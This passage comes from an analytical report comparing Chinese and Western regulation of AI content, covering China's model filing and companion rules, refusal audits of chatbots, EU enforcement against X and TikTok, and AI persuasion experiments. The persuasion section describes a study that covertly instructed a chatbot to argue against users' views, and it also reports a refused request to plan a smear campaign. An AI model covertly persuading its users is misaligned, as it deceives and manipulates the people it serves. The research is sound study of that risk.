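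After the tests, the company writes an assessment report. Under the 2024 document, a company that does its own assessment needs the report signed by its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking its legality. The company then files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. Filing is formally a registration, but Sheehan found that regulators in practice withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made it more like a licence. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time in the city to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

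A firm that only builds an application on another company's filed model has a lighter duty and registers with the local office. Both kinds of firms must show users which model they rely on and its number. After release, the company must monitor what users type. The 2024 document required measures such as suspending anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company set its own limit.

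Filing has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies completed more filings in those ten months (497) than in the whole of 2025 (446). The notices count only successes, so they do not include how many models regulators rejected or which tests those models failed. It is also uncertain whether companies apply every test carefully. The centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 standard thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI firms compete so fiercely.

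### Companions, ethics and the rules of 2026

Until late 2025 most of China's AI rules concerned content. *China's new AI rules*, from the privacy association IAPP, describes the earlier regulations as focused on content safety, algorithms and data, with little on ethics, autonomous AI agents or humanlike chatbots. Rules on labelling AI-made content took effect in September 2025. According to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law that October to add a clause on AI safety and development, effective from 1 January 2026. In spring 2026 ten departments issued rules requiring organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up ethics committees, with a further expert review for the riskiest projects.

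The most detailed of the new rules concern AI companions. Five departments published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of speech to provide ongoing emotional companionship. They do not cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools that provide no such companionship.

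The list of forbidden content begins, as in the older rules, with national security, subversion and separatism. It adds "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. But most of the new rules concern the user's state of mind. An AI companion may not encourage self-harm, manipulate users into harmful decisions or flatter them so much that they become dependent on it and their real relationships suffer. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer any other companion to a child under 14. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

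The trigger for a security assessment also differs. A provider must assess a companion service before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, whether or not the service could influence public opinion. Fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

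The theory of common knowledge does not predict these rules, because an AI companion talks to one person in private and is a poor tool for organising a crowd. Someone who spends every evening with one is, if anything, less likely to join a protest. If Beijing feared only joint action, it would have little reason to interfere, so the measures are good evidence that its regulators have other fears as well. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, see a general shift in regulation in 2026 from the performance of algorithms and the legality of content towards the effects of AI on psychology, behaviour and social relationships.

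The measures arguably also extend the reach of the state, because a provider has to know each user's age, keep an emergency contact and watch private conversations for signs of crisis. The same monitoring could pick up political remarks, but these detailed duties would be a roundabout way to find them, since the deep synthesis rules already require real names and a review of what users type.

Enforcement continues alongside the new legislation. In July 2026 the authorities announced the results of the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications. They had taken action against more than 14,000 products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals indicate a large effort, but not which fear motivated it.

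### What happens when people ask the models about politics

If the rules work as written, Chinese models should treat political questions about China differently from other questions, and differently from how foreign models treat them. Several audits have tried to measure these differences.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested how 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries answered questions about political figures in the six official UN languages. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when the question was in Russian. But the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, as did the French model Mistral, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some refusals occurred only because the model lacked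 information about the person.

Refusals are hard to interpret because a Chinese model may decline a question about a Chinese protest for the same reason it declines a question about any protest. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested for this with sets of three prompts that were identical except for the names of two cities and the word for the government, which pointed to China, a foreign country or an invented one. The foreign and invented places gave statistically equivalent results, so the effect was specific to China and not caused by naming a place. The study also paired political requests with non-political ones of similar severity, and compared Chinese models with American ones, to check whether any difference in refusals was concentrated in politics.

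*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily 19 models help with information operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead or manipulate a public. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, but the total score doesn't distinguish refusing to write propaganda from refusing to mention a forbidden subject. The researchers then tested claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. For ten of the 19 models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points compared with harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with the claims about China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%), which the researchers attributed to broad caution about politics. But they concluded that political censorship explained part of the low scores of two Chinese laboratories.

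Some of the agreement suggested by the headline scores would be an accident of measurement. A diplomat considering common rules who saw only those scores might conclude that Chinese developers shared the Western concern about disinformation and had dealt with it more successfully.

All three audits have a further weakness. Under the Chinese standard, a chatbot fails if it refuses more than 5% of ordinary questions about China's system and history, so companies have a strong incentive to make it give acceptable answers. Counting refusals misses this kind of control, because a chatbot that recited the official history of a massacre would score well. To detect such control, researchers have to check the answers against the facts, one event at a time.

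### Where the rules came from

Sheehan traced the wording of the first two rules back through state media, earlier regulations and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. His account only partly supports the view that the rules are censorship with some consumer protection added for show.

The recommendation rules began with Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012. It used an algorithm to give each reader a different stream of stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users any values. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied within days that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration had app stores block downloads of Toutiao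 for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public.

Toutiao carried vulgar stories and misleading medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks it was regulated mainly because an algorithm decided which stories people saw. The Party had largely controlled this since 1949, and even after private media and websites appeared, it could always hold someone responsible for featuring a story. The signatures on a chatbot's assessment report can be seen as restoring that arrangement, since they give the authorities three named people to blame.

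Deepfakes worried people in China for much the same reasons as elsewhere. In February 2019 somebody put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television drama, and the video spread across the Chinese internet. Viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the right to control one's own likeness. Two months later a legislative subcommittee announced an amendment to the civil code that forbade people to infringe this right by digital fabrication. That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store and caused another outcry, and in November the Cyberspace Administration issued a hurried rule on fake videos. These measures were not prompted by a threat to the Party, although the deep synthesis rules of 2022 added political conditions.

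The technology company Tencent also influenced the rules. In a 2020 report, its research institute argued that the term "deepfake" was unscientific and gave the whole technology a bad name, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted the new term and the report's much wider definition, which covered AI-written text and image enhancement, so Tencent may have brought more of its own products under the rules than it intended.

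People who advised on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that a magazine article was the reason for the clause on workers. In September 2020 *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and caused great public anger. Sheehan thinks the Cyberspace Administration is especially sensitive to such anger because monitoring online discussion is part of its job.

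At the same time, the police often detained the leaders of delivery workers' strikes, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser soon after an unpaid driver set himself on fire in January 2021. As with the posts that King and colleagues studied, the state tolerated complaints but punished people who organised, though in this case it also acted on the complaints. On this view, protecting workers also serves political security, because people no longer have a reason to gather over a grievance that officials have dealt with.

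This argument is too broad, because every popular measure makes a government safer, in a democracy as much as in an autocracy. If shorter hours for riders count as political control, so does a minimum wage. A more useful test is whether a government that did not fear its citizens' organising would want the same provision. It would surely want the rules on consent for face-swapping, price discrimination, fraud and virtual partners for children, but it would not want the duty to adjust top searches or the ban on harming the nation's image. A few provisions fall into both groups. Real-name registration, for example, helps the police find critics as easily as swindlers who clone people's voices.

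Sheehan's evidence is limited because much of the drafting took place behind closed doors, and advisers may remember having more influence than they did. His account also covers the first two rules, not the generative AI measures, where political conditions are more prominent. Still, he found no sign that Xi Jinping was closely involved in writing the rules, and describes them as the work of mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies. If he is right, China's "fears" of AI are those of many different people, some of whom fear the same things as their counterparts abroad.

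### How Chinese officials and scholars explain the rules

Officials present the rules as serving everyone. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the companion measures aim to help the industry develop healthily, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of individuals and organisations. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence alongside cybersecurity and information security among the risks that led to the measures. Such official lists rarely rank the aims, so they leave open which aim prevails in a conflict. The National Security Law does rank them, and treats political security as fundamental.

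Xin Yanyan (2026) offers a fuller defence in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares the draft of the companion measures with laws passed in New York and California. In Xin's account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and users as rational people who can decide how close to get to a chatbot, so it intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and companionship as a social matter, and calls on developers to build good values into the product. The argument is serious, and many Western parents would agree with the Chinese side of it, but it also gives the state a reason to decide what the good values are.

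Others accept the aims but criticise the drafting. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, welcome the companion measures as China's first rules specifically for such services, but object that the measures define central concepts loosely, leave unclear which companies are responsible and identify vulnerable people too crudely. Dong and Wang would add a user's mental condition as a ground for special protection, and set separate duties for firms that provide a companion directly and firms that provide it indirectly.

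Sheehan's main criticism is that the rules give Chinese citizens real protection from companies but none from the party-state. The algorithm registry is a good example. While officials were preparing it, an expert they consulted pointed to a New York City directory that lists the algorithms city agencies use, so that residents can see how their government makes decisions. China's registry also briefly describes each algorithm and its purpose, but it covers private firms' algorithms, and the firms give the regulator much more information than the public can see.

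## What Western information policy protects

Western governments and international bodies say they want to protect "information integrity". The phrase comes from computer security, where, as Yadav, Wanless and Lai explain, engineers use controls to keep a system's data accurate, reliable and consistent. An engineer can compare a damaged file with the original, but public debate has no original, so somebody has to decide what counts as damage.

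### Information integrity

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, uses the term "information integrity" for an information environment that offers accurate, evidence-based and varied sources, and in which people meet different ideas, make informed choices and exercise their rights. The United Nations' Global Principles for Information Integrity (2024) describes an ideal in which everyone has full freedom of expression and can get reliable information free from discrimination and hate. It also calls for a pluralistic information space that "champions human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future".

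Both definitions require variety as well as accuracy, so a country with a single, truthful newspaper would not qualify. The variety requirement is the main difference from China's rules, which also forbid false information but tell companies to favour mainstream values. The two organisations differ on who can pursue such a policy. In its Recommendation on the subject, the OECD calls these policies "only meaningful and effective in democratic systems", and the background to the text adds that governments should not control the information ecosystem. The UN could hardly limit such policies to democracies, since China and Russia are members. It settled for wording they could accept, under which an official could defend deleting posts about a protest as keeping society peaceful.

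Critics usually complain that the term is vague. Yadav and colleagues think it needs a consistent definition and scope before it can guide democracies. Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity* calls it highly contested and warns that governments and platform companies will apply any rules selectively, to suit those in power. The Centre for Law and Democracy (2024), a human rights organisation, reviewed a draft of the OECD text and found its preamble generally consistent with international standards, though imprecise in places.

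### What the EU requires of large platforms

The European Union has gone furthest in turning the idea into law. Its Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), places special duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires each company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. An independent auditor checks its compliance, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

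Freedom of expression is one of the fundamental rights on the list, so a platform that deletes lawful political argument on a large scale creates a risk that it must assess. The *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) from the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, treats free expression under its own heading, separate from civic discourse and elections.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommends that platforms set up a team with local knowledge for each election and keep their election measures running, starting one to six months before the election period and continuing until at least a month after the vote. Under the guidelines, platforms should help users find official information on how and where to vote, attach independent fact-checkers' verdicts to identified disinformation,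 and label government-controlled accounts, including those of EU member states.

These recommendations are close to what Farrell and Schneier's theory predicts for a democracy. They mostly concern the voting process and the identity of speakers, two things that a democracy needs its citizens to agree on. However, the election-related information whose risks the Commission wants platforms to study includes material used to organise demonstrations and rallies. This would worry a critic, because Chinese regulators single out services that can mobilise the public, and the Commission appears to share that interest. But the Commission does not ask platforms to remove such material, and it tells them to consider freedom of association when choosing any measure.

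Quaritsch's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed three elections held under these rules, in Romania (November 2024), Germany (February 2025) and Poland (May 2025). Observers reported covert networks and other deceptive behaviour at all three, and these seem to have worried the public more than false statements did. In Romania, influencers took money to promote a candidate without disclosing it. In Poland, people impersonated candidates, and TikTok videos alleging fraud drew millions of views. The platforms reported that their measures had worked, but journalists and civil society groups often reported that they had not. Quaritsch could not determine who was right, because outsiders see too little of what happens on the platforms and nobody has defined what makes a measure effective. *From First to Second Iteration*, a comparison by the civil society groups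 Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in the second set of platform reports, published in November 2025.

### One case from start to finish

The Commission placed X, formerly Twitter, under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act in April 2023 and opened a formal investigation that December. In July 2024 it sent X preliminary findings. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) puts the length of the inquiry at two years.

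X had broken three transparency duties. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation fraud. Anyone could buy the mark without X checking who they were. Second, X's library of advertisements was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use. Third, X obstructed researchers who wanted its public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to correct the other two breaches.

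X then proposed a plan to improve the search function of its advertising library, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and drop contract terms that forbade them to collect it automatically. On 15 June 2026 the board of national regulators advised that the plan as a whole was insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. The Commission accepted it in July anyway, after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

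The case will have taken about three years from investigation to audit, while an election campaign lasts a few weeks. None of the three breaches depended on what anyone had said on X. The investigation into information manipulation there continued separately, and when Quaritsch wrote, after the fine, the Commission had not yet published any decision about elections or civic discourse.

The closest candidate is a case against TikTok that began with Romania's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an independent who had polled in single figures, won the first round on 24 November 2024. Romanian intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign of about 25,000 TikTok accounts, and the Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December. The European Commission opened its investigation later that month. Hodea (2026) reports in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*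 that it was still open in October 2026. A Commission spokesman said the aim was to ensure that the vote reflected the will of the citizens, not to favour any candidate.

Enforcement on other subjects has moved faster. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes enforcement in those six months as centred on children's safety and addictive design. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* reported a preliminary finding about videos on sadness and body image that the feed repeatedly shows to vulnerable users. So although protecting elections is a stated aim of Western policy, its enforcement has so far protected consumers, researchers and teenagers more than voters. This may be because regulators find it easier to prove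 that a badge is misleading than that a platform has damaged civic discourse.

### Limits on the state itself

Many people in democracies also fear what their own government could do with AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a short list of banned practices, in force since 2 February 2025, and several of them concern the state. (The Act's separate duty to mark AI-made content concerns deception.)

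The EU's ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits. A system is illegal if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A welfare office could not, for instance, refuse a benefit because noise complaints from neighbours had lowered an applicant's score. The ban the Commission proposed in 2021 applied only to public authorities, and legislators extended it to companies. Western debate about the ban often invoked China's social credit system. However, that system consists largely of blacklists of firms and people who have broken legal obligations, and few places in China ever gave citizens a single score.

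The EU AI Act forbids systems that infer a person's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as facial images. It also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and request it within 24 hours.

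According to the theory of common knowledge, an opposition needs to organise before it can compete, and a camera that identifies everyone at a rally makes organising riskier. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, so a government that called a protest movement a security threat might escape the bans altogether.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify those who attended. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act prohibited this, since its ban covers live recognition and police can photograph a crowd and search for the faces later. The march went ahead in June with a very large crowd. Hungary, an EU member that V-Dem then classed as an electoral autocracy, had thus authorized the use of AI for a purpose the Act's bans are meant to prevent.

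### How the United States changed course

The American government now regards much of this policy as the danger. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, which accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech under the pretext of fighting misinformation. He forbade federal officials to take part in or fund any unconstitutional restriction of Americans' speech, and told the Attorney General to investigate what officials had done over the previous four years.

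In April 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, closed his department's office on foreign information manipulation. The office had inherited the staff and work of the Global Engagement Center, whose legal authority Congress had let lapse in December 2024. The Center tracked propaganda from Russia, China, Iran and terrorist groups, and in 2023 it published a report on Beijing's efforts to shape foreign media. Rubio said the office had cost more than $50 million a year and had silenced Americans. The Center was meant to work on foreign propaganda, but it had given a grant to a British group, the Global Disinformation Index, which also rated several conservative American news sites as high risks for advertisers. The Center's defenders said the grant had paid for different work. Its critics did not think the difference mattered, since public money had supported an organisation that was costing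 American publishers income because of their journalism.

The quarrel soon extended to Europe. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance attacked the annulment of Romania's election and said that a democracy was not strong to begin with if some foreign digital advertising could destroy it. Quaritsch reports that the administration has threatened trade retaliation if the EU fines American platforms. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, Rubio called it an attack on the American people. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for what it called efforts to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the platform law, and the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In July 2026 The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026)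 still described the law as under fierce attack in the United States. France supported the fine, and the French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) called compliance obligatory.

Yet the United States regulates one kind of AI-made content quite strictly. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The House of Representatives passed the Act by 409 votes to 2. Civil liberties groups objected that the deadline would lead platforms to delete images before checking whether the requests were valid. They also noted that the president had joked to Congress about using the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he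 was. The Act is aimed at a harm to the population, however, and not at harm to a ruler. Congress had in mind teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The law would cover a fake nude of the president too, but not an unflattering fake of him giving a speech.

The same harm has shown that Europe's existing rules were not enough. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes how X users in late 2025 and early 2026 could ask the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. She reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. An EU ban on such tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has.

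Britain comes between the two. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to act against illegal content, which includes foreign interference and intimate images shared without consent. It is a crime to knowingly send a false message intending to cause real harm, but recognised news publishers are exempt. Parliament dropped a plan to regulate content that is legal but harmful to adults, after an argument much like the American one. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's ban on live facial recognition, and police in London routinely compare the faces of passers-by with watchlists.

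### Can AI change people's minds?

Much of the case for these policies assumes that AI can mislead or persuade large numbers of voters. The 2026 experiments leave little doubt that it can persuade people who talk with it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, then rated the policy again. The persuader was either an AI model or one of several kinds of human, including debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

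| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it said. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The truth of the claims hardly mattered, because participants could barely tell when a partner was making inaccurate ones. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised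 donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

Other experiments also found an immediate effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with ordinary campaign advertisements in surveys of 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that talking with an AI made people less confident in their views on subjects such as housing and immigration for up to 21 days, and never more confident. This is relevant to the fear of confusion, since a voter who is less sure of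 everything is easier to unsettle. But Farrell and Schneier are concerned with doubt about who won an election, which is quite different from being less confident in one's opinion on housing.

In all of these studies, the researchers arranged the conversations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research of this kind forces people to hear the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when nobody is forced. They built a chatbot resembling commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had a chatbot secretly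 instructed to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third had an ordinary chatbot and, at the end, one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted 21 voters in 100 to the side it argued for, and the covert campaign would have shifted one in 100. The covert campaign's effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

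The covert chatbot failed mainly because it seldom had an opening to discuss basic income. It raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw the chatbot mention it, although the researchers had picked a topic with many openings and added features to create more. The views of users who did see the argument shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark of about 54 words gave them much less argument than the long, fact-filled replies in the other experiments. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

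These results reconcile the two sets of experiments fairly well. AI persuades people more the longer and more willingly they listen, and most people rarely discuss politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with it in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Their study covered only one country and one issue that few people feel strongly about. Its secret instructions were restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive than instructions alone can make it. The researchers expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, but say that even an effect of this size could matter in a close election, and that opportunities to persuade may grow as people use chatbots more.

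### Foreign operations and how many people they reach

Governments do use AI to influence people abroad. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported closing accounts behind several covert operations. One operation, probably Russian, had produced posts in German about that year's federal election. Its X account had some 27,000 followers and its Telegram channel 1,755 subscribers, in a country with about 60 million voters. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user later returned with status reports implying that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI found matching posts, but few signs that real people had noticed them.

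Occasionally one of these products reaches beyond its usual small audience. In February 2025, a Russian operation that researchers call Overload, which often clones voices with AI, circulated a fake entertainment-news video claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. The video was seen millions of times, and nearly all of that audience came from Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. sharing it.

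Operators may also try to reach people through the chatbots themselves. A network of sites known as Pravda republishes Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them a third of the time. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% cited the network. The false claims appeared mostly where reliable sources had written little. The results probably differ because of the questions. NewsGuard tested the worst case by asking about stories the network was pushing, which few ordinary users would ask about.

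Counting accounts or articles is much easier than finding out whether anyone changed their mind. In November 2026 EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a disinformation newsletter, covered Russian interference aimed at Spain's elections of 29 November. The campaign is evidence of Russian intentions, but showing its effect on the vote would require different evidence. Romania is the most serious case on record, because a court annulled an election over it. Even that case is unclear, since the Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, one of the country's governing parties, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. TikTok says that it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. Nobody has shown how many votes any of this changed, or whether AI had much to do with it.

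### The free-speech objection

Critics of these policies, including the Trump administration, point out that most political falsehoods are legal. They argue that if officials may not ban a statement, they should not be able to pressure the company that carries it into removing it. The US Supreme Court unanimously accepted this principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which held that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing speech they dislike. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it threw out a suit over the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts caused them harm. The Court therefore did not settle where persuasion ends and coercion begins. In Europe, critics have a similar worry about the phrase "negative effects on civic discourse", which is undefined and covers lawful speech.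 A company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover has a reason to delete anything doubtful.

Another concern is who will hold these powers next. A government that can tell platforms to reduce disinformation can come to regard its opponents' claims as disinformation, and Hungary under Orbán shows that EU membership does not guarantee restraint.

Defenders reply that the European duties concern how a platform works and leave its users free to say what they like. The X case supports them, since the Commission asked only for verification badges that don't mislead users, a working advertising library and data for researchers. They can add that American platforms already remove lawful posts under their own rules, with less explanation than the EU requires, and that the owner's choice of algorithm also affects whose posts people see. Users in the EU can challenge a removal, and companies can take the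 Commission to court.

I find the reply convincing for disclosure and much less so for civic discourse.

A rule requiring platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement applies whether or not the advertisement is true, and it would bind a future leader like Orbán as much as his opponents. A duty to reduce harm to public debate requires someone to judge that debate, and the Commission has not yet had to defend such a judgment in a decision.

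The experiments offer some support both for and against restricting what chatbots may say. If covert persuasion by chatbot usually moves about one voter in a hundred, a government needs a better reason than mass manipulation for such restrictions. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can only persuade people through its answers, so outsiders can detect a change by regularly asking it the same questions. That remedy removes no speech. But the classic argument for leaving falsehood to open debate is that listeners will sort it out for themselves, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could not, since they found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones.

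## Whether regime type explains the differences

China's rules on AI content protect the Party's image and its hold on power, while Western rules mostly leave the people in office to defend themselves. But China also differs from the Western democracies in wealth, in the strength of its AI companies and in which officials write the rules, and any of these could explain the contrast. Comparing many documents and countries can help separate the effect of regime type from the effects of these other factors, as can studying cases in which only one factor changes.

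### American and Chinese documents side by side

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 documents on AI, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that they collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, technical standards, executive orders and company papers. They read each one line by line in its original language and picked out 430 passages about the risks of AI or ways of governing it. They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject. Overlap was "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if there was partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

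| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Systems that users cannot see into; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attacks to find faults |
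| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Seven of the eight risks overlapped at least moderately, which counts against the idea that the two governments fear different things. But there were large differences even within some risks graded as moderate, especially dangerous capabilities (abilities that could threaten national security).

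The United States and China both worried that AI could help someone make chemical weapons, but they tested for it differently. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its safety tests, but filed them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A chatbot that never named a banned substance but gave good advice on purifying one might therefore pass the Chinese test, which covered forbidden text, and fail the American one, which measured whether a model makes an attack easier.

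The American documents also showed much more concern about AI that persuades people on a large scale. This looks like the democratic fear that Farrell and Schneier's theory predicts, but the concern came from companies, chiefly in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Biden's order did not mention it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked risks in April 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that China's rules on algorithms have always singled out services that can mobilise the public, so Chinese officials may have a similar fear under another name.

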